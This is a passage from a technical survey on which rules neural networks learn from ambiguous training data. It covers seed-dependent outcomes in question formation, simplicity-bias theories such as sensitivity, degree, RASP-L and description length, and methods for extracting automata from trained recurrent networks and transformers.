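- **Right-branching:** the relative clause comes after the main verb, as in "my zebra does see the newts that do sleep".
- **Centre-embedded:** the relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "my zebra that the newts do see does sleep".

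In the right-branching sentence, each auxiliary comes soon after the noun it agrees with. In the centre-embedded one, "does" must agree with "zebra", although "newts" is closer. A network that predicts the words of such sentences must track which noun belongs to which verb. This could also help explain the advantage of language modelling, since a network trained only on the output could copy the sentence without working out its structure.

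Qin and colleagues kept the questions ambiguous and changed only the copying examples, training networks from 50 random seeds on each data set. Most networks learned the structural rule when all the copying examples were centre-embedded, but none did when they were all right-branching or when there were none. Every network was perfect on familiar questions.

Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded copies with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to follow the structural rule. With 99% right-branching copies, networks consistently followed the linear rule. Networks trained without the last 1% of centre-embedded copies, however, scored about 25%, the same as random guessing among the four auxiliaries, so right-branching sentences alone were not enough to teach a general linear rule.

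### Mixed data make training unstable

On the original mixture of copies, every run passed through a stage in which it followed the linear rule completely, scoring 0% on the distinguishing set. Accuracy then rose, but in many runs it swung up and down for the rest of training. To measure this, Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and calculated the average change between consecutive tests:

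TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the accuracy at test t, and |T| is the number of tests. Over 150 tests, a single jump from 0% to 100% gives an average change of only 0.67 percentage points. A network whose accuracy moves by 20 points from each test to the next has an average change of 20 points.

Qin and colleagues compared five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching copies. With every mixture, stable runs ended near 0% or 100%, while unstable runs often ended in between. Mixtures dominated by one kind of sentence produced more stable runs. They interpret the instability as competition between the two rules, which fits the earlier finding that both can exist in one network.

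Accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect during these swings, so it did not reveal them. The seed alone could also determine which rule a network learned. Li and colleagues found an attention pattern that helps predict the rule learned by each of 79 networks that differed essentially only in seed.

### Complexity and diversity

Qin and colleagues separate two properties of the copied sentences. Complexity is the share that are centre-embedded, and it influences which rule a network learns. Diversity is the number of different sentence structures, counting sentences that differ only in their words as one structure. It influences whether the network learns a general rule at all.

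To vary diversity alone, the researchers used 50,000 centre-embedded copies each time but changed the number of structures:

| Different structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
| About 5 to 20 | Unstable training |
| At least 50 | Most runs settle on the structural rule |

Networks trained on only one sentence structure applied the structural rule when turning statements with that structure, or a similar one, into questions. They scored about 25% on very different structures, but a test that used new words in the training structure might not reveal this failure.

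The researchers found the same three stages with 99% right-branching copies when they varied the structures in the remaining 1%. In that case, high diversity led to the linear rule. More varied data therefore made networks more consistent but not necessarily correct.

These data sets are much simpler than natural text. Yang and colleagues instead trained transformers on 10 to 100 million words of speech transcripts and simple writing, then compared the probabilities each network assigned to a correct question that followed the structural rule and an incorrect one that followed the linear rule. The networks gave the correct question the higher probability only 52% to 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Removing the rare training sentences that distinguish the rules did not lower these scores. GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on far more text, scored 79%.

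### Two peaks across 80 seeds

Training with enough random seeds shows the range of outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 80 transformers on question formation for each combination of network size and data mixture. They trained them for twice as many steps as the earlier studies.

When 10% of the copies were centre-embedded, the average score was about 80%, up from near zero with smaller shares. But individual networks scored either 0%, the score the linear rule produces, or between 80% and 100%. Changing the mixture changed the odds of each outcome, but some networks learned the linear rule even when every copy was centre-embedded.

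Depth had a different effect. With 90% centre-embedded copies, most three-layer networks scored around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the three-layer networks were too small to learn either rule fully. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, but it was sometimes the wrong one.

The scoring method alone can produce two peaks. If the probability a network assigns to one auxiliary shifts slightly past 50%, its most probable answer changes. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, and still found two peaks.

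### Two peaks on a knowledge test

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much. Instead, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The results for the smaller model, with 80 random resets per mixture, were:

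| Share of MMLU questions in training | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most models |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around or above 25% for all models |

Random guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means a model failed to answer in the required format. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to take the test, though some models in the better group also recovered some knowledge. At the 10% mixture, the larger model scored around or above chance with every seed. The loss again had separate peaks on MMLU, but only one on the general training text.

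This experiment shows chance differences in whether models learn a skill, rather than in which rule they learn, because there was no rival rule like the linear one. The models also shared their original training and differed only in their reset layers and later training.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoided that limitation by studying Pythia language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but at different points in training.

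The model abruptly began to succeed when several attention heads learned the patterns the task needed. Most of the improvement also appeared when those patterns were copied into a version of the model saved just before the change. The main tests each used a single prompt, so they show when a model first solved that prompt rather than how well it had learned the skill in general.

### What an average over seeds hides

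As in the songbird studies, an average may not describe any individual. Most of the three-layer networks did score around 70%, but the average would be the same if seven out of ten networks always followed the structural rule and the other three never did.

Averages can also misrepresent the effect of network size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of networks that succeeded rose more gradually. A researcher who trained only one network per size could see either a jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the random seeds.

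On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as networks became wider. The networks that succeeded kept improving with width, and the average fell only because fewer networks succeeded at intermediate widths.

The share of seeds that follow each rule is therefore more informative than the average, but estimating it takes many runs. If one network in ten learns the linear rule, an experiment with five seeds has a 59% chance of producing no such network, while one with 80 seeds will almost certainly produce at least one.

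## Why training picks one rule over another

The random seed determines which rule some networks learn, but networks of the same architecture also tend to learn the same rule. Most explanations for this assume that training favours the simplest rule that fits the data, but they differ in how they define simplicity. A rule may count as simple because its output rarely changes when one input symbol changes, because its formula multiplies few inputs together, because a transformer can carry it out with a short program, or because it takes few bits to write down.

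### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at a particular bit string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings of length n:

asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of positions i where flipping xᵢ changes f(x))

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity on 9 bits is 9. For majority (whether a string has more ones than zeros), flipping a bit changes the answer only when exactly four of the other eight bits are ones. That happens in 70 of 256 cases, so the average sensitivity is 9 × 70/256, or about 2.46. The gap widens on longer strings because average sensitivity grows in proportion to the string length n for parity, but only in proportion to √n for majority.

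Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of long strings only if its weights are very finely tuned. When the answer depends on every bit, attention has to spread over all n positions, and changing one bit shifts the result by only about 1/n. To turn that shift into the opposite answer, the network must magnify it, using either large weights or layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread. This also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

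The researchers measure this effect as sharpness. They nudge the weights slightly in a random direction and take the average squared change in the output. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the sharpness on very long strings is at least

asₙ(f)/n − (a term that shrinks as the network gets wider)

For parity, the theorem guarantees a change close to 1, however small the nudge to the weights. Replacing every answer with 0 would cause a change of the same size. For majority, the guaranteed change falls toward zero as strings get longer. A transformer that computes parity therefore sits at a sharp minimum, where the loss is low but rises steeply nearby. If training tends to find flatter minima, as some other research suggests, it will tend to miss this one. A network that stops just beside it will fail on long enough strings.

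Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority and two other low-sensitivity functions.

Transformers also favor low sensitivity when they answer for strings they weren't trained on. The researchers generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Over all 1,024 strings, the transformers' answers had a lower average sensitivity than the original functions. The fewer strings the transformers had seen, the lower their average sensitivity was.

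The theory can also explain why a scratchpad makes parity easy. If the network writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays small at any length. In the experiments, sharpness with a scratchpad was still low at lengths of around 300.

The theorem applies only to very long strings and to transformers in which every position can draw on the whole string, which is not true of most language models. It describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes.

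### Lowest degree

If we code each bit as 1 or −1, we can write any function of the bits as a sum of products:

f(x) = Σ c_T · (product of the xᵢ with i in T)

The sum runs over all sets T of inputs, and each c_T is a number. The degree of the function is the number of inputs in the largest product with a nonzero coefficient. Parity of n bits is the single product x₁x₂…xₙ, so its degree is n. Majority of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3.

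Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study networks that train on every input except those in a withheld region. They propose that, among the functions that fit the training data, networks tend toward the one with the least weight on high-degree products. Suppose that the intended rule is x₁x₂, but x₂ is always 1 in training:

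| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Intended rule x₁x₂ | Lowest-degree fit x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −1 |

The lowest-degree fit is perfect in training and wrong on every unseen input.

The same reasoning applies to parity when the training strings contain few ones. If ones are coded as −1 and zeros as 1, and the two-bit string with two ones is left out of training, the lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. This is right on the three training strings but gives −3 on the withheld string, where the answer is 1. Abbe and colleagues prove that if the training strings have at most r ones, some function of degree r or less always fits them. When the strings are longer than r bits, a network biased toward low-degree functions will learn that function instead of parity, which would explain why it fails on strings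 with more ones than it saw in training.

The researchers prove that the bias exists in some simple models, including networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values. They then trained transformers with 15 inputs on three target functions. When every position could attend to every other, the networks learned functions very close to the lowest-degree fit. But the bias was weaker in three other cases:

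- **Fully connected networks:** these often kept part of the higher-degree product.
- **Few irrelevant inputs:** the researchers trained a transformer on the parity of four bits with one bit always set to 1. With no other inputs, it almost recovered the full parity rule. Adding a few irrelevant inputs was enough to bring the lowest-degree fit back.
- **Attention only to earlier positions, with no position encoding:** the result depended on which input was constant.

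In the last case, the researchers used 16 inputs, and each target was the product of two of them. If x₂ is constant in training, every fit that uses only x₁ and x₂ has the form (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂, where α is 0 for the lowest-degree fit and 1 for the intended rule. For the target x₁x₂, α averaged −0.02 when x₂ was constant and 0.55 when x₁ was. The two problems differ only in the order of the inputs, so degree alone cannot explain the difference. Adding position encodings reduced the 0.55 to 0.17. In most of the other positions tested, α stayed near 0 with or without the encodings.

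### Program length

Degree takes no account of how a transformer computes. RASP, a programming language from 2021, was an attempt to describe this. Its operations mirror the layers of a transformer, and it has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restrict RASP to operations they expect transformers to learn easily. In the restricted language, RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with position numbers.

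Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program solves it.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails elsewhere.

Behind the conjecture is a simple model of learning, in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data.

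The researchers found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized well on all four. For example, a transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. The researchers could not write short programs for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated symbols, and transformers failed to generalize on these. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs five or more symbols longer than those in training. The third condition also mattered, since the network did not generalize at all when all the counting sequences in training had the same length.

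Zhou and colleagues also found a case where program length and degree give opposite predictions. The task was to output 1 only if all 20 input bits were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so the lowest-degree function that fits the data doesn't depend on them. But a program that checks every position for a 0 takes one line, and skipping five positions would make it longer. The transformer got every test string right, including those with a 0 among the last five bits.

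Abbe and colleagues replied that this is a boundary case because every input matters to the answer. In their experiments, networks again learned the lowest-degree fit once there were enough irrelevant inputs. Both accounts could be right about different tasks, but neither gives a precise boundary between those tasks.

A practical weakness of the conjecture is that nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program, so failing to find a short one doesn't show that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that training won't necessarily find a short program that does exist, because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together chaotically.

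### A proof for an idealized learner

C-RASP is a more precisely defined relative of RASP-L. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet a condition and compare such counts. Majority takes one comparison, `#[1] > #[0]`, which means there are more ones than zeros. No C-RASP program can compute parity for strings of every length.

With a language this precise, it is possible to prove things about length generalization. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, do so for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner sees the right answers for all strings of up to n/2 symbols. It considers every transformer that fits them and can read n symbols, and it chooses one, Tₙ, whose complexity R is almost as low as possible:

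R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + (the lowest R of any transformer that fits)

R adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on the distance between two positions. Without this penalty, a network could attend strongly across distances that never occurred in training and make errors on longer strings.

Huang and colleagues prove that for a large class of tasks, including many that C-RASP programs can solve, once n is large enough the learner is correct on all strings of up to n symbols, even though it was given only those of up to n/2. Conversely, they prove that if a task is outside the class, the learner cannot keep succeeding in this way while R stays below a fixed limit.

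Real training does not search all transformers or minimize R. Huang and colleagues argue only that standard initial weights tend to keep the penalty on attention low. Like Gold's, the guarantee also gives no bound on when learning will succeed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute, for C-RASP programs in general, how long the training strings must be. For a restricted class of programs, a sufficient length is computable, but it can grow exponentially with program size.

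For any fixed k, C-RASP can express the language of strings with an even number of a's and at most k of them, so transformers should generalize to longer strings. In experiments they don't, even when k is only 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, offer an explanation based on the amount of training data. They prove an upper limit on the number of training strings needed, which grows exponentially with k for this language. For the language of strings with more than k a's, the limit grows only polynomially, and their transformers generalized much better. The failures therefore don't contradict the theory, although an upper limit doesn't prove that a learner needs that many strings.

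### Description length

Training a sequence model normally minimizes cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the training strings with the model's probabilities. This loss does not include the model's complexity, so a wrong rule can have a lower loss than the exact grammar.

Suppose a generator of aⁿbⁿ stops with probability 1/3 at each step, so that n = 1 has probability 1/3 and n = 2 has probability 2/9. In a sample of 1,000 strings, the largest n might be 16. The exact grammar assigns a probability of (2/3)¹⁶, about 0.15%, to longer strings. A rival rule that never goes beyond n = 16 can share this probability among the strings that do occur, which lowers cross-entropy by about 0.0022 bits per string. This difference is tiny, but minimizing cross-entropy still favors the wrong rule.

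Minimum description length adds the cost of the model itself:

total = (bits to describe the model) + (bits to encode the data with it)

Over 1,000 strings, the rival rule saves only 2.2 bits in the second term. Stating its cut-off takes at least four bits, the number needed to distinguish 16 values, so the exact grammar has the lower total.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), networks trained on a minimum description length score learned aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The networks were small enough that the researchers could prove them correct for every n. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) cites *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), among other work, for the claim that cross-entropy favours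 incorrect solutions on formal languages.

Their comment concerns an attempt by R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths to give a network a preference for simple languages without changing the loss. McCoy and Griffiths first trained an LSTM on thousands of formal languages, most of them simple, to find initial weights from which it could learn a new language quickly. The network then learned each test language from a few examples with ordinary cross-entropy. On aⁿbⁿ, it reached a perfect score on the 25 most frequent strings. Well and colleagues instead checked whether it ended the string at the right point for every n up to 1,000:

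| Training strings | Largest n in training | Largest n with a correct ending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

Well and colleagues tested one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths released. After training on 1,000 strings, the network counted well beyond its training range, but then it began to end strings too early, and the error grew with n. Ten thousand times as much data did not help. An LSTM can represent the exact rule, so the architecture is probably not the obstacle. With longer training, the loss on test strings tended to rise as the loss on training strings fell. Well and colleagues conclude that good initial weights are not a substitute for a preference built into the objective.

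Mészáros and colleagues use description length to ask how an ideal learner should complete a prompt that breaks a rule. Before seeing any data, this learner gives each possible explanation a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that explanation. An explanation that takes ten more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

On familiar prompts, enough data will outweigh any such starting preference. But if two explanations differ only on broken prompts like `bbaab`, more data won't change their relative weights, so the ideal learner's answer on those prompts will always depend on its starting preference.

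No algorithm can compute K, so the researchers present this as a standard of rational behaviour rather than a method. It also doesn't fully explain how real networks behave. A single set of weights gives one prediction for each prompt, but the architectures they tested completed the same broken prompts very differently.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP and sensitivity with five other theories of what transformers can do. They worked out whether each task is easy or hard under each theory, then trained transformers from scratch on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task, they tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, with five seeds each. A task counted as easy if at least one of the 135 networks scored above 90% at every input size, on a scale where chance is 0%.

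Sixteen tasks had both an outcome and predictions from most of the theories. The table divides each theory's predictions into hard and easy ones:

| Theory | What it assumes or measures | "Hard" and right | "Easy" and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention counts earlier positions | 8 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| Star-free | Each head picks out a single position | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| AC⁰ | A shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
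| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that compare a sum with a threshold | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| MPC | Many small computers exchange messages in a few rounds | 2 of 2 | 6 of 14 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from the start of the input to the rest | 4 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Sensitivity | How often flipping one bit changes the answer | 1 of 1 | 4 of 5 |

C-RASP did best, with 13 of 16 predictions right. Sensitivity was right on 5 of 6, but it applies only to functions of bits. Across all the theories, 79% of the "hard" predictions were right, but only 49% of the "easy" ones were. One reason is that an "easy" prediction often means only that some transformer could solve the task, or that the theory does not rule it out, so training may still not find the solution.

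Transformers failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so a baseline that predicts failure on every task would also have scored 10, as many as the star-free theory and more than AC⁰, TC⁰, MPC or BAPO. C-RASP can express Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting, but this counts among its 13 correct predictions only because a single network out of 135 generalized on that task.

C-RASP predicts that balanced brackets with limited depth are easy to learn, with either one or two types of bracket, but no network generalized on either task. Its prediction also failed for induction, the task of finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and outputting the symbol that followed it. C-RASP cannot express induction because its attention gives equal weight to every position it counts, whereas a real attention head can select positions by their content. But transformers learned the task and generalized under 5 of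 the 27 combinations.

### A wrong rule or no rule

A theory can correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. Several of the theories class parity as hard because their model of a transformer cannot express it. But the transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained on parity failed even on 8-bit strings. There are only 256 of these, so a network could have memorized all the answers. Yet with 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on the training data itself was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that, of the seven theories, sensitivity comes closest to the real reason, because it concerns what a transformer can learn through training.

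Other transformers have learned parity at a fixed length. Hahn and Rofin trained some on strings of up to 30 bits, although they discarded the runs that failed. Liu and colleagues trained theirs to give the parity after every bit, which may have helped because each string provided many answers to learn from instead of one. Altabaa and colleagues found something similar when they trained transformers to determine whether a graph contains a particular connection. The transformers could not learn the task from the final answer alone, but did learn it when they received feedback on every connection.

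A network that scores near 50% on its training data has learned no useful rule, which is a different failure from learning a definite but wrong rule, such as x₁ instead of x₁x₂.

The seven-theory comparison is mostly about whether a network will succeed, so it is weak evidence about which of two rules the network will learn. All seven theories classify functions of a few fixed bits as easy, including both x₁ and x₁x₂. C-RASP can express both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule. To predict which of two learnable rules training will pick, a theory has to rank them, as the lowest-degree and shortest-program accounts do.

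### Simplest by which measure?

The two bracket rules show how much such a ranking depends on the measure:

| Measure | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production rules in a grammar | 3 | 2 | Nesting |
| Average sensitivity at length 20 | 7.05 | 0.64 | Nesting |
| Levels of counting in C-RASP | 1 | 2 | Equal-count |

The grammar for nested brackets replaces S with (S)S or with nothing. The grammar for the equal-count rule, which lets closing brackets come first, needs a third replacement, S with )S(S. The nesting rule has lower average sensitivity because far fewer strings satisfy it, so flipping one bracket rarely changes the answer. In C-RASP, the equal-count rule is the single comparison `#[(] = #[)]`. The nesting rule also requires that no position have more closing than opening brackets up to that point, `#[#[)] > #[(]] = 0`, which puts one count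 inside another.

None of these measures fully explains which rule each of the 270 bracket networks learned. Each level of counting in C-RASP roughly corresponds to a layer, which is consistent with no one-layer network learning the nesting rule. But many three-layer networks learned the equal-count rule, and weight decay favored different rules at different depths.

Changing the architecture can reverse a ranking. Parity is simple for a recurrent network because an automaton needs only two states to compute it, but C-RASP cannot express it. The data format also matters. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers with labels marking matching digits, then tested them on longer sums in which a 1 carries through every digit. The transformers generalized well when they wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, but not when they wrote it in the usual order. In reverse order,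 each step needs only the previous digit of the answer to work out the carry.

Description length only partly avoids this problem. Changing the programming language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is negligible when two explanations differ by thousands of bits. But the bracket rules differ by only a few symbols, so the choice of language can determine which is shorter. Anyone who uses simplicity to explain which rule a network learned therefore needs to name the measure before training. Otherwise, they can too easily pick a measure afterwards that makes the learned rule the simplest.

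## Finding the learned rule by queries and by inspecting the network

No measure of simplicity reliably predicts which rule a network will learn, so an experimenter has to find out from the trained network. A distinguishing set can only separate rules that someone has already thought of. Other methods start from the network itself. Some build a description of its rule from its answers to chosen strings, and others examine its internal workings. They need different kinds of access:

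| Method | What the experimenter needs |
|---|---|
| Extracting an automaton | The network's answer to any string and, in practice, its internal vectors |
| Comparing continuations | The network's next-symbol probabilities and the intended automaton |
| Altering parts of the network | The weights |
| Predicting the rule from attention | The attention patterns, and many similar networks whose rules are already known |

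### Learning an automaton by asking questions

In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that reconstructs an unknown finite automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first, a membership query, is whether the language contains a particular string. The second, an equivalence query, is whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the reply must include a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

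L* keeps the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. Each entry records whether the language contains that prefix followed by that continuation. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state until a new continuation gives them different entries.

Suppose we want to know whether a network has learned parity, accepting only strings with an odd number of ones. L* starts with the empty string, written ε, as its only prefix and its only continuation:

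1. It queries ε, 0 and 1. The network rejects ε and 0 but accepts 1.
2. The row for 1 differs from the row for ε, so 1 becomes a second state. To find out where each symbol leads from there, L* queries 10 and 11. The network accepts 10 and rejects 11.
3. Every row now matches one of the two states, so L* proposes an automaton. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it, which is the parity automaton.

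If the network does follow parity, the answer to the equivalence query is yes, and L* stops after five membership queries.

Now suppose the network has instead learned to accept strings with exactly one 1. It gives the same five answers, so L* again proposes the parity automaton. This time there is a counterexample, 111, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. L* adds 111 and its prefixes to the table. The rows for ε and 11 look the same, because the network rejects both strings. But adding a 1 to each gives 1, which the network accepts, and 111, which it rejects. The two prefixes cannot be the same state, so L* adds the continuation 1 as a new column:

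| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | reject | accept |
| 1 | accept | reject |
| 11 | reject | reject |
| 111 | reject | reject |

The table now has three different rows, which give L* three states: no 1s so far, one 1, and two or more. The automaton it builds from them is correct. This rule agrees with parity on every string with at most two 1s, so a network trained only on such strings could learn either rule. L* identifies which one the network learned, even if nobody had proposed that rule as an alternative to parity.

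### A recurrent network as the teacher

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries are much harder because they concern infinitely many strings. An experimenter could compare the network with the proposed automaton on random strings, but finding a difference may take a very long time if the two nearly always agree.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's hidden states to guide the search. They divide the space of hidden states into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton. When this automaton disagrees with the one from L* about a string, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the program splits one of its regions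 and continues. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but the two automata can agree and still both be wrong about the network.

The method worked well on simple languages. The researchers trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, and recovered the correct automaton from each in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and recovered the exact training language from 36 of them. An older method, which divides each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

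Weiss and colleagues then tried balanced brackets with letters mixed in, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. They trained two networks to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep. L* could only produce a series of approximations, each correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The search then found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted. Random sampling found none in 400 seconds.

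Another network was trained to recognize simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the search quickly found that it also accepted `25.net` and `5x.nem`, neither of which contains an @. The test strings came from the same generators as the training strings, so they were unlikely to expose such errors.

The extraction did not reveal what rule the email network followed. After about three minutes, L* produced a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and then it ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this network's behaviour. One counterexample is enough to show that a network has not learned the intended rule, but the rule it did learn may have no compact description. Extraction can also stop too early, as in one case where it settled on a two-state automaton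 that matched the network poorly.

### Extraction from transformers

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, adapted the method to one-layer transformers by using final-layer vectors in place of hidden states. A transformer can give an output at every position, so they extracted Moore machines, automata that produce an output in each state.

The researchers first trained transformers on valid strings only, to mark which symbols could legally come next. One of the languages contains only repetitions of 01. The intended machine has three states. In one, a 0 can come next, and in another, a 1 can. The third is a dead state that the machine enters after any illegal symbol and never leaves. They extracted the same machine from all three of their transformers. It had only the first two states, and an illegal symbol left its state unchanged. After 001,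 for example, it gave the same output as after 01 and marked the end of the string as legal.

No training string reached the dead state, so the two machines agree on all the training data. The extracted machine is an alternative rule that the researchers did not have to guess in advance. It is also a small version of the walker between two walls that Liu and colleagues studied, where stepping into a wall has no effect.

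The usual accuracy score could not reveal the difference between the intended machine and the extracted one. It counts a string as accepted only if the transformer marks every symbol as legal, so outputs after the first illegal symbol don't affect the score. The transformers scored 100% on random strings of about 100 symbols. The researchers also compared the outputs at every position, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The transformers scored 0.045 against the intended machine and 1.000 against the extracted one.

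An extracted machine can also follow the intended rule more closely than the network it came from. In a second experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers on random strings to predict the intended machine's state after each symbol. One language contained even-length strings of zeros. Extraction returned the intended two-state machine from all three transformers, which had trained on strings of 32 symbols. The machine matched their outputs perfectly on strings of about 10 symbols, but agreement fell to 0.64 at about 100 symbols and 0.44 at 1,000. Extracting the intended machine is therefore weak evidence that a network follows it on longer strings, unless someone has compared the two at those lengths.

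Even tests on long random strings can miss errors. For the language of strings containing only ones, the machine should enter the dead state at the first 0 and stay there. The transformers predicted the state perfectly on random strings of about 1,000 symbols. But a single symbol has less influence through attention in a longer string, so Adriaensen and Maene tried a 0 followed by a long run of ones. The transformer they examined began to give the wrong state at position 54. Random strings hardly ever contain such a long run of ones, so the random test had almost no chance of finding this error.

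### When two prefixes share a state

The table in L* relies on an older idea from language theory, that two prefixes share a state if every continuation has the same result after both. For parity, 1 and 100 share a state because any continuation that makes one odd also makes the other odd. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when this relation sorts all prefixes into finitely many groups, and its smallest automaton has one state per group.

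In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues use this idea to test whether a network that predicts symbols has recovered a known automaton. A more common test is whether the network's next symbol is legal. They prove that a network that always gives exactly the right set of legal next symbols must have the whole language right. But a network that is almost always right may still be far from recovering the language.

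Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that ignores the game so far and gives each column a probability of 1/7 keeps no information about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 discs tall, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. Two different boards may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so a test has to use longer sequences of moves to tell them apart.

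Vafa and colleagues therefore use two tests that compare longer continuations:

- **Compression:** take two prefixes that lead to the same state, such as `()` and `(())`. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** take two prefixes that lead to different states, such as `(` and `(((`. The network should allow the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Here the shortest is `))`, which is legal after `(((` but not after `(`.

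They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The researchers used real pickup and drop-off points but generated the routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and as random walks. The largest transformers had 1.5 billion parameters.

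| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Location readable from the network's vectors | Passes compression test | Finds distinguishing continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns of results show that the first two transformers had not learned the map, and that the third often treated the same situation differently depending on what led to it. The first two columns, taken alone, suggest that all three had learned the map.

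Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk transformer. The map contained streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the flaws in the transformer's map.

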